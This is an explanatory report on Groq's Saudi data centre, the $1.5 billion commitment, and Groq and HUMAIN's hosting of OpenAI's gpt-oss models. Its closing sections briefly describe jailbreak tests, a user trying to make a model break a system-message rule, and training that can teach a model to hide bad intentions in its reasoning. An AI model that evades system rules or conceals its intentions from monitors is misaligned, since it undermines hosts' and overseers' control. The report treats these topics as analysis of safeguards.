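# Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion commitment to Groq and Groq's work with HUMAIN

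## What is Groq, and why did it build a data centre in Saudi Arabia?

On 10 February 2025, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, the American chip company Groq announced that Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion to expanding Groq's AI computing capacity in the Kingdom. The money was to enlarge a data centre in the eastern city of Dammam, where Groq had begun installing its chips two months earlier. That first cluster came out of a partnership with Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the state oil company Aramco. HUMAIN, the Saudi AI company that Groq later supplied, did not yet exist.

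A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Groq's business is inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It writes them one at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Providers usually charge by the million tokens and measure speed in tokens per second.

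### How the chip works

To generate each token, a processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. When it serves a single user, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed of the answer depends mostly on the speed of the memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for most AI work, keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, whereas Groq's chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), keeps them on the processor itself. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* gives the bandwidth of this on-chip memory as upwards of 80 terabytes per second, compared with about eight for a GPU's external memory.

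The LPU also lacks much of the circuitry that ordinary processors use to schedule operations while running. Instead, Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets in advance which circuit will perform each operation, on which clock tick, and where the result will go. In workshop slides for Argonne National Laboratory, Groq (2024) described a chip with no hardware caches, so the compiler can determine where all data will be at any moment. Timing is also predictable between chips, so when one finishes its share of the calculation, the next is ready to receive the result. Groq compares this to an assembly line.

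The drawback of this design is that each chip holds only 230 megabytes, according to a Groq product brief (2024). A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill about 304 chips. The system also needs room for the running record of the conversation that the model consults as it writes. The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips* describes Groq running a model of this size, Meta's Llama 2 70B, on 576 chips. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, got more than 300 tokens per second from that system in a demonstration, and said a typical GPU setup produces 10 to 30.

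That trade makes more sense for buyers who want fast answers than for those who want to serve many users cheaply. *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) compared Nvidia systems with another 576-chip Groq system, running Mixtral, a model that fits on one or two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Groq's hardware did better than an Nvidia system tuned to answer each user as fast as possible, but roughly ten times worse per dollar of components than one tuned to serve many users at once. The analysis priced Groq's first-generation chip, whose successor was not due until 2025. But the need for many chips is part of the design. Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, now builds a rack of 256 LPUs that together hold 128 gigabytes.

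So 19,000 LPUs, the number Groq installed at Dammam, is a less imposing figure than 19,000 GPUs would be. Together they hold about 4.4 terabytes, as much as 55 H100s, or enough for some 33 copies of the 576-chip Llama system. (They read that memory far faster, of course, which is the reason to buy them.)

### How Groq made its money

Ross started the project at Google that became the Tensor Processing Unit, Google's in-house AI chip. He left and founded Groq in 2016 with Douglas Wightman, a former Google X engineer who was its first chief executive. Ross said in a Masters of Scale podcast interview, *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, that Groq planned to sell hardware first and use the proceeds to build a cloud service. Groq struggled to find buyers because potential customers already had systems that worked, and using its hardware would have taken a lot of work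 for speed they did not think they needed.

That changed in February 2024, when Groq put a chatbot on its website, a developer's video of Groq's speed spread on X, and thousands of developers asked for access. Groq served them through GroqCloud, which rents out models running on its chips. *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* (Goldman, 2024) reported that 300,000 developers were using the service by August, the vast majority of them for free. Ross told Goldman that Groq had opened paid access to "little over 30 customers" because it lacked the capacity for more. Groq had just raised $640 million, at a valuation of $2.8 billion, largely to buy that capacity.

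Groq also continued to sell hardware. SiliconANGLE's *AI model-optimized chip developer Groq receives $1.5B commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes Groq's standard product as the GroqRack, a cabinet of eight servers with eight LPUs in each. Groq also sold data-centre operating services to companies such as Bell Canada. The cloud business by itself lost money. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, cites investor documents for 2025 that list more than $40 million in cloud revenue and more than $64 million in expenses.

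According to Sacra, Groq told investors it expected a little over $500 million in revenue for 2025. Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, citing The Information, reported that Groq expected about $500 million in revenue that year from its Saudi data-centre business. If both figures are right, Groq expected nearly all of its revenue to come from Saudi Arabia and less than a tenth from the service that made it famous.

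### From a memorandum to a running cluster

The Saudi project became public at LEAP in March 2024, when Groq and Aramco Digital signed a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intent). Arab News' *Aramco's tech arm takes the lead as global giants sign deals* (2024) described the project as a "potential partnership" to establish the world's largest AI computing centre in the Kingdom. Tareq Amin, then Aramco Digital's chief executive, spoke of it as a dream.

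At the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September, Ross told Bloomberg (*Chip Startup Groq Backs Saudi AI Ambitions With Aramco Deal*, 2024) that the centre would start with 19,000 LPUs, would be running by the end of the year, and could later grow to 200,000. Groq would operate the centre and Aramco would pay for it, at a cost "in the order of nine figures" (at least $100 million). Aramco Digital planned to sell the computing power through nawat, its online marketplace.

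It is less clear whether Aramco paid for all of that first stage. Groq's chief revenue officer, Ian Andrew, later told Computer Weekly, in *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work*, that the $1.5 billion came on top of money Groq had already spent on the 2024 cluster. He would not give the total. The two accounts could both be true if the companies shared the cost, but the September description of a centre that Aramco would fund was a statement of the plan and doesn't show who actually paid.

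According to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025), Groq loaded its racks onto Boeing 747s in the second half of December, and its engineers and Aramco Digital's worked through the holidays to set them up. At 64 chips per rack, 19,000 LPUs fill roughly 300 racks.

Groq has given two figures for how long this took. Groq's press release for the commitment, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025), says the cluster came online "in just eight days". Ross wrote on LinkedIn, in a post quoted by Data Center Dynamics (2025), that Groq built it in 51 days. The figures seem to measure different stretches of the work, so both can be true. In the podcast interview, Ross counted from the signing of the contract until almost 20,000 chips were "up and running and serving traffic". The eight days would then fit the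 last stage, from the arrival of the racks to their switching on, though Groq has not published the start and end dates for that count. If the cluster was running by the end of December, 51 days puts the contract in about the second week of November. Ross also dated the decision to go ahead to about four months before completion, close to the September summit. Neither figure can include constructing a building, so a hall with power and cooling must already have been available.

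The target set in September was a live service by the end of 2024, but GroqCloud opened its Dammam region at LEAP on 10 February 2025. At the event, Ross, Amin and Aramco's chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, ran a reasoning model, the Saudi-made Arabic model Allam and text-to-speech models live from the data centre. Groq now called the cluster the largest in the region, and Computer Weekly noted that the partners had quietly dropped their ambition to have the largest in the world.

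### Each side's reasons

Ross told Bloomberg that Saudi Arabia was attractive because it had cheap energy and available land, and because four billion people were close enough for a signal to reach the data centre and return within 100 milliseconds.

The last of these reasons is weaker than it seems. At 300 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about 1.7 seconds to write, so a tenth of a second of travel hardly changes the user's experience, though it matters more in spoken conversation, where people notice short pauses. Ross made much the same point on the podcast, saying Groq's speed let it complete a query sooner than rivals "even from halfway around the world". Energy is a better reason. Mark Heaps, Groq's chief technology evangelist, told Data Center Dynamics that Saudi Arabia could fund the project because it had unlimited affordable electricity.

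Capital was probably Groq's strongest reason for building in Saudi Arabia. Groq had more demand than its chips could meet, and Ross told Bloomberg that its partner Aramco was "planning to do massive capital deployments". The $1.5 billion was more than twice what Groq had raised from investors the previous August.

For Saudi Arabia, the project was part of Vision 2030, the government's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Heaps described computing as an industry the country could enter as fossil fuels decline. In the September release from Groq (2024), Amin spoke of bringing advanced technology into the country, and the partners expected the centre to attract foreign companies and create skilled jobs for Saudis. Andrew added data sovereignty, a motive the press releases had left out: government and industry could use AI without their data leaving the country. US export controls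 had also made Nvidia's newest chips hard to get, and Groq told Bloomberg that it expected no such trouble with its own.

Selling computing to the rest of the world is the most doubtful part of the Saudi case. Amrik Sangha, a lawyer who advises companies building data centres in the Gulf, told Computer Weekly that the region has so little capacity that its countries usually run their services on data centres elsewhere, and that it has none to spare for Europe and Africa. But Groq's Ross said the Dammam site served traffic from around the world, and his colleague Andrew named the Middle East, North Africa, West Asia and Europe as the main sources. Sangha was speaking of data centres in general, and Dammam may be an exception. Neither executive gave traffic volumes, so it is hard to say how large an exception it is.

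### What the capacity figures mean

Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) gave the September targets as 5.28 million tokens per second by the end of 2024 and 53 million by 2025. The 2024 target would be about 456 billion tokens a day, or about 278 tokens per second from each of 19,000 LPUs.

Groq said in a release of the same date that the centre would be processing "billions of tokens per day" by the end of 2024. Nine billion tokens a day would be 2% of 456 billion.

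Most likely, one number is peak capacity and the other is expected use. Peak capacity is what the chips could produce if they all ran at full speed all day. Use depends on how many people send requests, and when. The daily figures in Groq's release look like a forecast of demand, because Groq paired the billions with hundreds of thousands of developers and the "hundreds of billions" it foresaw in 2025 with millions of developers. The design also leaves some chips idle. The weights are stored on the chips, so every large model on offer ties up hundreds of LPUs even when nobody is using it.

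The 2025 target is a tenfold rise, close to the increase from 19,000 to 200,000 LPUs that Ross described to Bloomberg without giving a year. Output per chip would therefore barely change, which suggests Groq planned to grow by adding more of the same hardware.

| Target | Tokens per second | LPUs | Per LPU | Per day at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5.28 million | 19,000 | 278 | 456 billion |
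| 2025 | 53 million | 200,000 | 265 | 4.6 trillion |
| Long-term goal | 1 billion | about 3.5 million | 286 | 86 trillion |

A second account of the summit, Middle East AI News' *Groq to offer on-demand services from Saudi Arabia by year end* (2024), supports the first row. It reports that Ross promised 25 million tokens per second across the whole company by the end of March 2025, with 20% of that, or 5 million, in Saudi Arabia.

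The last row combines two statements made months apart. At the summit, Ross said the goal was to eventually produce one billion tokens per second from Saudi Arabia, which he said would need about 600 megawatts. In 2025, Andrew told Computer Weekly that the Saudi sites would take "probably over 3.5 million LPUs" that year, which he called a rough calculation. At 278 tokens per second per LPU, producing a billion tokens per second would require 3.6 million LPUs, so Andrew was probably describing Ross's goal as a number of chips, but with a much earlier date.

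All of these rates depend on which model is assumed to be running, since a small model yields far more tokens per chip than a large one. Ross's 600 megawatts works out at 0.6 joules per token, whereas the benchmark figures Groq gave The Next Platform for Llama 2 70B were 1 to 3 joules. He must have had a lighter model or a more efficient system in mind. Andrew's figure of 3.5 million LPUs was about 184 times the number Groq had running at Dammam in February 2025.

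## What did the $1.5 billion commitment promise, and what was delivered?

Groq announced the $1.5 billion commitment at the same LEAP event where it opened its Dammam data centre to GroqCloud customers, but the commitment was for work after that launch. Groq said little about this work in its press release, describing it as "expanded delivery" of its inference infrastructure. The models that Ross and his partners demonstrated that day ran on LPUs already in place, so they showed that the first cluster worked.

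In Reuters' first story, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*, Sophia (2025) noted that the commitment came without specifics on timing or location. In a longer version under the same headline, Sophia and Nellis (2025) reported that Groq would receive the money during 2025 and use it to expand the existing site in Dammam. Groq told them it already had the US export licences it needed. Groq's Ian Andrew told Computer Weekly about a wider plan to add more Saudi sites during the year.

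Data Center Dynamics wrote that the larger site would support the "development" of Allam, an Arabic model belonging to the Saudi government's data and AI authority. But Mark Heaps of Groq had told the same outlet that the site was for inference only, with "no training whatsoever". Groq's chips could therefore run Allam for users but would not train it.

### Who was paying whom?

Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) called the deal an investment that Groq and Aramco Digital had announced together. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) lists it among $14.9 billion of AI investments and projects from the first day of LEAP. Much of that list consists of foreign companies promising to spend money in the Kingdom, such as Salesforce with $500 million and Databricks with $300 million. On Groq's account, the money in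 its own deal went the other way, from Saudi Arabia to a foreign supplier. So the ministry's word "investment" doesn't settle who was paying. (The sums the ministry itemised come to about $4.6 billion, less than a third of the total.)

Some of the trade press took the money for a funding round. Clarke (2025), in *Groq raises US$1.5 billion as Saudi Arabia invests in AI*, expected Groq to use it to make more LPUs and thought it could also pay for new chip designs. Other accounts named different payers:

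| Account | Term for the deal | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, February 2025 | Commitment | The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia |
| MCIT, February 2025 | Investment | Unclear; Groq and Aramco Digital announced it |
| Middle East AI News, February 2025 | Combined investment | Aramco and Groq |
| Clarke | Money raised | Saudi Arabia |
| Computer Weekly | Pledge | Aramco |
| Middle East AI News, July 2025 | Commitment | Aramco Digital |

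These words describe three different kinds of deal. Under a customer contract, the Saudi side would pay Groq for chips, and perhaps for running them, and Groq would record the payments as revenue as it delivered. If Saudi Arabia had bought equity, it would own part of Groq. Groq could spend the money on anything, including the new designs that Clarke had in mind, but could not count it as revenue. In a joint capital project, Groq and Aramco would each put money into the data centre and share what it earned. The $1.5 billion would be the cost of the whole project, so Groq would receive less than that from the Saudi side.

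Equity is the least likely of the three. At Groq's August 2024 valuation of $2.8 billion, $1.5 billion of new shares would have given Saudi Arabia about 35% of the company, and none of these reports mentions a Saudi stake. In July 2025 the technology news site The Information still gave $2.8 billion as Groq's last valuation. Groq (2025) named ten of its backers that September, none of them Saudi.

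The best evidence for a customer contract is Groq's statement to investors that its Saudi contracts would help bring in revenue in 2025, which Jaiswal (2025) reported in *AI chip startup Groq discusses $6 billion valuation, The Information reports*. This fits both "expanded delivery" and the September 2024 plan, in which Aramco would pay for the centre and Groq would run it.

A joint project is harder to rule out. Ross told Masters of Scale that Groq deploys around the world through partnerships, and Groq had already spent its own money on the first cluster. The most likely arrangement is a contract under which Aramco or another Saudi state body would pay Groq to install and operate LPUs, possibly with Groq contributing some of its own capital.

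### The terms nobody published

Neither Groq nor its Saudi partners have published the contract or said who signed it for the Saudi side. Tareq Amin's appearance on stage with Ross doesn't identify the signatory, because Middle East AI News described Amin as already the former chief executive of Aramco Digital by the time of the event.

The parties also gave no number of LPUs, no delivery dates and no schedule of payments within the year. They did not say who would own the machines or how they would split the revenue from GroqCloud customers who used them. Perhaps most importantly, they did not say whether the Saudi side had to buy a minimum amount. If there was no minimum, $1.5 billion could be a ceiling, and Saudi Arabia could spend far less without breaking the agreement.

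Without a chip count, it is hard to say how much computing the money should have bought. As an illustration, if the whole sum paid for the expansion from 19,000 to 200,000 LPUs that Ross had described in 2024, the 181,000 added chips would have cost about $8,300 each, installed. At that price, the first 19,000 LPUs would have cost about $158 million, which is consistent with Ross's nine-figure estimate for the first stage.

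The same arithmetic makes the "over 3.5 million LPUs" that Andrew mentioned to Computer Weekly doubtful. $1.5 billion divided among that many chips is about $430 each, including servers, networking and installation. For the first stage, even $100 million, the smallest nine-figure sum, works out at more than $5,000 per chip. Either Andrew was counting on much more money than Groq had announced, or the figure was wrong.

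### Groq looks for cash

On 9 July 2025 The Information reported that Groq was talking to investors about raising $300 million to $500 million, at a valuation of $6 billion including the new money. According to Jaiswal, Groq wanted the cash to fulfil the Saudi deal.

A hardware supplier often has to pay for chips and servers before the customer pays for the finished system, so even a company with a $1.5 billion customer can run short of cash. But Groq had said in February that the Saudi money would arrive during the year, and a large early payment would have reduced its need for investors. Groq's search for investors suggests, but doesn't prove, that not much had arrived by July or that Groq could collect the money only after delivering.

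The $500 million that Middle East AI News attributed to Groq's Saudi business alone may be too high. Jaiswal, describing the same story, wrote only that the Saudi contracts would help Groq bring in about that much, which could be its revenue from all sources. This version fits better with Groq's forecast for the whole company. Saudi Arabia would still have accounted for much of the total, since Groq's cloud revenue was small, but the exact share is unknown.

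### Did the Saudi deal cause the forecast cut?

Three weeks later, The Information published *AI Chipmaker Groq Slashes Projections Soon After Sharing With Investors*. Groq had lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from more than $2 billion to just over $500 million, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*. The Information's video programme covered the story on 30 July. Groq had probably made the cut by 9 July, because reports from that day already included the $500 million figure.

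A Groq spokesperson told The Information that the company had moved some of its projected revenue to 2026 because it lacked data-centre capacity. The later forecasts only partly support this explanation. TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025), drawing on the newspaper Business Korea, gives them as $1.2 billion for 2026 and $1.9 billion for 2027. Even the 2027 figure is lower than what Groq had first expected to earn in 2025. If all of the $1.5 billion cut from the 2025 forecast had moved to 2026, the forecast for that year should have been at least $1.5 billion, so some of the revenue must have been delayed beyond 2026 or lost.

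The Saudi deal may explain the lower forecast, because the forecast fell by $1.5 billion, the value of the deal. Techzine says Groq shared the higher forecast at around the time of the Saudi announcement, and Business Korea's unnamed industry sources thought the deal had probably been delayed. TrendForce cites The Information as reporting that Saudi Arabia began importing chips from Nvidia and AMD after its agreement with Groq, which increased competition for data-centre space in the region. If so, the Saudi deal and Groq's own explanation for the lower forecast could be parts of the same explanation.

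But Groq did not say where it was short of space, and it was expanding elsewhere. Computer Weekly described a planned cluster of about 130,000 LPUs with a Norwegian data-centre operator, nearly seven times the size of the one in Dammam. A shortage there could also have held back revenue. Groq's chief operating officer partly disputed the story, suggesting to reporters that there might have been a misunderstanding. Techzine does not explain what the misunderstanding was, and Groq's spokesperson accepted that some revenue had moved.

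The matching figures are also weaker evidence than they look. If the original $2 billion included the entire Saudi deal, removing the deal would leave $500 million, none of it from Saudi Arabia. Yet Groq was telling investors that Saudi contracts would help bring in that remaining $500 million. If Saudi Arabia accounted for most of it, then on the same assumption only a little over $1 billion of Saudi revenue had been removed from the year's total, and the other nearly $500 million of the cut came from elsewhere in the business.

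Delays in Saudi Arabia probably explain a good part of the cut, because it is hard to see where else Groq could have lost so much expected revenue. But delays are far from proof that the whole deal had collapsed, and the reduced forecast suggests that Groq still expected Saudi payments in 2025.

The cut did not put investors off. By the end of July the amount under discussion had risen to about $600 million, and on 17 September Groq announced $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion. Disruptive, an investment firm in Dallas, led the round and put its total investment in Groq at nearly $350 million. Groq now had more than it had been seeking in July to fulfil the Saudi contract. Its announcement mentioned existing data centres in the Middle East but gave no news of the $1.5 billion. (By August 2026 its valuation had fallen by half, as Asia Business Daily's *Valuation Drops from $6.9 Billion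 to $3.5 Billion* reports.)

### The evidence on delivery

No public source gives the number of LPUs added in Saudi Arabia after the original 19,000 or records a payment under the commitment. Groq is a private company and does not have to publish either. The only public information on these points is a few general statements from 2025.

In February, Groq presented the $1.5 billion as a follow-up to the first cluster at the Dammam data centre, and Andrew also treated the two as separate. But after HUMAIN launched in May and named Groq as an inference provider, Groq described the data centre as "part of a $1.5 billion commitment", which makes it harder to work out how much was delivered. If the first cluster counts towards the $1.5 billion, Groq could say it had delivered part of the commitment without installing another chip.

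The closest thing to a claim of new construction came in September, when Groq's chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, reportedly said that demand was strong enough for Groq to be expanding its Saudi capacity. The report is TBPN Digest's *Groq COO Sunny Madra on the White House AI dinner* (2025), which summarizes an interview. It gives no chip count or date and spells HUMAIN as "Humane", so it is not a reliable record of Madra's exact words. An expansion under way in September would also have had little time to earn much of the year's expected revenue.

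On 13 October the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Ross. MCIT's *Minister of communications Meets with Groq Founder and CEO* (2025) describes a discussion about "expanding collaboration" in accelerator technologies and sustainable computing. The ministry did not mention the $1.5 billion or any chips, delivered or still to come. The meeting would have been a natural occasion to report progress, since it took place eight months after the announcement and less than three months before the end of the year in which Groq was to receive the money.

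Groq would probably have announced a second shipment on the scale of the 200,000-LPU plan, which would have been more than nine times the size of the first. It had publicised the aircraft that carried the first racks, the number of chips and the number of days it took to get them running. Saudi buyers announce such things too. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in September 2026 HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco said AMD chips were live in the Kingdom and serving customers. Groq's silence is therefore evidence against a second shipment of that size, though a few thousand extra chips could easily have been installed without an announcement.

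## What did Groq and HUMAIN launch together, and what does hosting gpt-oss in the Kingdom change?

Groq published little about the chips the $1.5 billion was to buy, but it announced a new use for the ones it already had in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, on 5 August 2025. Groq put them into service the same day with HUMAIN, a Saudi state company less than three months old.

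### HUMAIN becomes Groq's partner

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, just before President Trump visited the Kingdom. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owned HUMAIN, and the crown prince chairs both. According to *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), a press release circulated on PIF's behalf, HUMAIN would operate and invest in every part of the AI business, from data centres and cloud services to an Arabic language model. It would also buy hardware and "streamline various data center initiatives". Groq's cluster was one of the best known of these initiatives.

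OODA Loop's *Saudi's new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference*, which summarizes a news story based on two unnamed sources, reported that HUMAIN had chosen Groq for inference and Tareq Amin as chief executive. The choices were probably connected, since Amin led Aramco Digital when it became Groq's partner.

Groq then announced that HUMAIN had named it "an official inference provider", but gave no number of chips, minimum purchase or contract length. The role was not exclusive. In October HUMAIN also chose Qualcomm equipment for inference, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm.

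In practice, the title seems to have meant that HUMAIN put its name on Groq's existing cloud service. On the partnership's website, HUMAIN offered open models such as Meta's Llama and told developers to connect with a Groq API key, the code that identifies a GroqCloud account. HUMAIN also said on the site that it was helping to power more than 1.5 million developers, the same number Groq was then giving for its users worldwide.

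### The models, their speed and their price

The gpt-oss models were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists Groq among the hardware companies that OpenAI worked with on the release, which helps explain how Groq could offer the models on the first day.

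Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Both use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small networks, the experts, and selects four of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, which makes it faster. It still needs all the parameters in memory, because the next token may go to different experts.

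This matters because the LPU has so little memory. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model takes up 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes. That fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU but would fill 284 LPUs, and the smaller model would fill another 60. If Groq kept the weights in the compressed format that OpenAI published, one copy of each model would occupy less than 2% of the 19,000 LPUs at Dammam. Serving many customers would take more copies, plus working memory, but the weights of ten copies of each model would still fit in under a fifth of the cluster. Groq could easily have launched the models without adding chips, so we can't infer from the launch whether the $1.5 billion expansion had begun.

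Groq (2025) published the speeds and prices in its launch announcement:

| | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Size of the weights | 65 GB | 14 GB |
| Context | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Claimed speed, tokens per second | over 500 | over 1,000 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.15 | $0.10 |
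| Price per million output tokens | $0.75 | $0.50 |

The context is the amount of text the model can process at once. Here "128K" means 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words.

Suppose a user asks the larger model for a detailed review of a 20,000-token contract. The model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 3,000-token answer. At 500 tokens per second, the 5,000 tokens take ten seconds, and the user sees the answer begin after about four (plus the time the model needs to read the contract). The input costs 20,000 × $0.15 / 1,000,000 = $0.003. If Groq charges for reasoning as output, as is usual, the output costs 5,000 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.00375. The review costs about two-thirds of a cent in total. The smaller model would write the same number of tokens in five seconds, for $0.0045 in all.

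Harder questions take longer. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-20B used an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem in a mathematics competition. At Groq's speed and price, each problem would take at least 20 seconds and cost at least one cent.

HUMAIN and Groq gave the same speeds, but neither said where it had measured them, so the figures may not apply to Dammam. Groq also published a single worldwide price list. Amin had claimed on a podcast, quoted in Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025), that AI data centres cost about 30% less to build and own in Saudi Arabia than anywhere else. If he was right, Groq was not passing the saving on to Saudi customers in particular.

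OpenAI rated the larger model close to o4-mini, one of its paid models at the time. On a broad test of knowledge, the larger model scored 90.0% in English but 82.7% on a professional Arabic translation. The smaller model dropped further, from 85.3% to 76.3%, which matters to anyone choosing it to save money. As of late 2026, neither is among the leading open-weight models, and both are small by comparison. Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reports that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many as gpt-oss-120B, is due in the Kingdom in December.

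### Whose data centre was it?

Groq and HUMAIN issued separate press releases on 5 August that describe rather different things. Groq announced a worldwide service on GroqCloud, with "local support in Saudi Arabia" through HUMAIN, but did not promise that data would stay in the Kingdom. HUMAIN (2025) announced a "full-scale deployment" inside its own "sovereign data centers", with all activity subject to Saudi law. Amin praised the speed and cost of Groq's chips in Groq's release and said "This is what AI sovereignty looks like" in HUMAIN's.

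The data centres described as HUMAIN's were almost certainly Groq's Dammam site. Middle East AI News' *Groq & HUMAIN deploy Open AI models on Day Zero* placed the Saudi part of the launch at Groq's Dammam data centre. A month earlier, Groq (2025) had listed its capacity by country and partner in a release about a new site in Finland, and it named HUMAIN as the partner for Saudi Arabia. Groq had publicised no other Saudi site, and HUMAIN had hardly had time to build one.

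It is much more doubtful that HUMAIN owned the site. In October, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* still counted the cluster among the assets of Aramco, which was then planning to move AI assets into HUMAIN. So in August, HUMAIN was probably describing the data centre as its own when another state-controlled company owned it and Groq operated it.

The worldwide service must have relied mostly on other sites. In its July release, Groq put its whole network at more than 20 million tokens per second. If Dammam had reached its original target of 5.28 million, it would have supplied about a quarter of that.

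### Could a customer keep its requests in the Kingdom?

Groq said in an undated answer on its support forum that only customers on its Enterprise plan could have their requests sent to a particular region or data centre. Customers on the Free and Developer plans used a global address and could not choose. Groq's Ian Andrew told Computer Weekly that a region was more likely to serve a request that came from nearby. A developer in Riyadh on either plan would therefore usually reach Dammam, but a particular request could still go to Finland or the United States.

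It was also difficult for users to confirm that the Saudi site was handling their requests. When one asked on the forum how to do this, Groq replied with an employee's email address.

HUMAIN had told "Saudi individuals and organizations" that they could now use the models legally and securely. That could be true for a ministry or bank with an Enterprise contract. But Groq's routing did not support that promise for an individual developer on a standard plan, unless HUMAIN sold separate access that kept requests in the country. The partnership's website sent developers to GroqCloud, which suggests that HUMAIN did not sell such access.

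An Enterprise customer's data may still leave the Kingdom through the built-in tools, although the models run in Dammam. Groq offered web search with both models, and a search sends a query, which could include details from a confidential document, to an outside service that may be abroad. Switching search off avoids this but makes the models less accurate. Without it, gpt-oss-120B gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20B to 91%.

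### What changes when the host has the weights

When customers use ChatGPT or OpenAI's paid API, their prompts go to OpenAI, which can screen them, change the model or close the account. The host in Dammam runs its own copy of gpt-oss, so OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts and can't switch the model off. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can't add protections or revoke access once the weights are released. It attached a usage policy to the models but has no technical means of enforcing it on someone else's machines.

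Hosting gpt-oss in the Kingdom means Saudi Arabia no longer depends on Washington or OpenAI for continued access to the models. If either decided to cut off Saudi users, the existing copies would keep working. The Kingdom still depended on Groq, which ran the chips and could have stopped the service. But HUMAIN could have moved the models to other hardware, since the larger one needs only a single GPU.

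Legal control is harder to establish. Processing data in Dammam brings it under Saudi law, and HUMAIN called the service "fully compliant", though it cited no decision by a Saudi regulator. American law may also apply, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American cloud providers to hand over data they control, including data stored abroad. But there may be little to hand over, since Groq tells its users that it discards prompts after generating a response.

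The launch was also less of a first than it appeared. Groq had been running other open models in Dammam since February. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* (2025) relayed HUMAIN's view that the launch would open up AI tools that infrastructure and compliance rules had previously limited. But any Saudi bank with a suitable GPU could have downloaded gpt-oss that same day and run it in its own building, with more control over its data than GroqCloud could offer. For such a bank, the advantage of Groq and HUMAIN's service was that it was fast and required no hardware or specialist staff.

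### Who supplies the safeguards?

OpenAI trained both models to refuse harmful requests, and they did about as well as o4-mini on tests of disallowed content and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal). The weights include the effects of that training, but not the filters and monitoring that OpenAI runs around its own services. The model card warns that some companies will need "extra safeguards" to match those protections.

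Some of this work falls to the host because of how the models rank instructions. OpenAI trained them to put the system message first, then instructions from an app's developer, then the user's. A host can set the system message to impose rules on every app that runs on its service. But the models follow this ranking less reliably than o4-mini does. In one test, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to get the model to say it anyway. The larger model obeyed the system message in 78% of cases and the smaller in 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. A host that relied on written instructions alone would let through a good deal that a separate filter might catch.

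OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss models to keep their chain of thought clean, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. A host can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. However, the reasoning may contain false or offensive material, so OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

When they announced the launch, Groq and HUMAIN did not mention any such measures, including a filter for harmful requests, monitoring for misuse or a division of responsibility between them. Groq blocks access to GroqCloud from a few places, including Russia, Iran and Greater China, according to its list of regions, but this doesn't control what customers elsewhere do with the service. Groq's policy of discarding prompts protects privacy but makes misuse harder to investigate afterwards, though Groq could still screen requests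 as they arrive.

This gap probably matters little for the most serious dangers. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120B to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. Anyone determined to misuse the models could also download them and remove the refusals instead of using the versions hosted in Dammam. Missing safeguards matter more for ordinary services, such as a government chatbot that a user tricks into revealing its instructions, or one that gives a citizen confident but false information.

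A host can use the system message to block instructions for making weapons, but also to block criticism of a government. There is no sign that Groq or HUMAIN has blocked such criticism. But because they host the models instead of OpenAI, the choice of what to block belongs to a private American company and a company chaired by the Saudi crown prince. Neither has published the rules it applies.

### HUMAIN ONE

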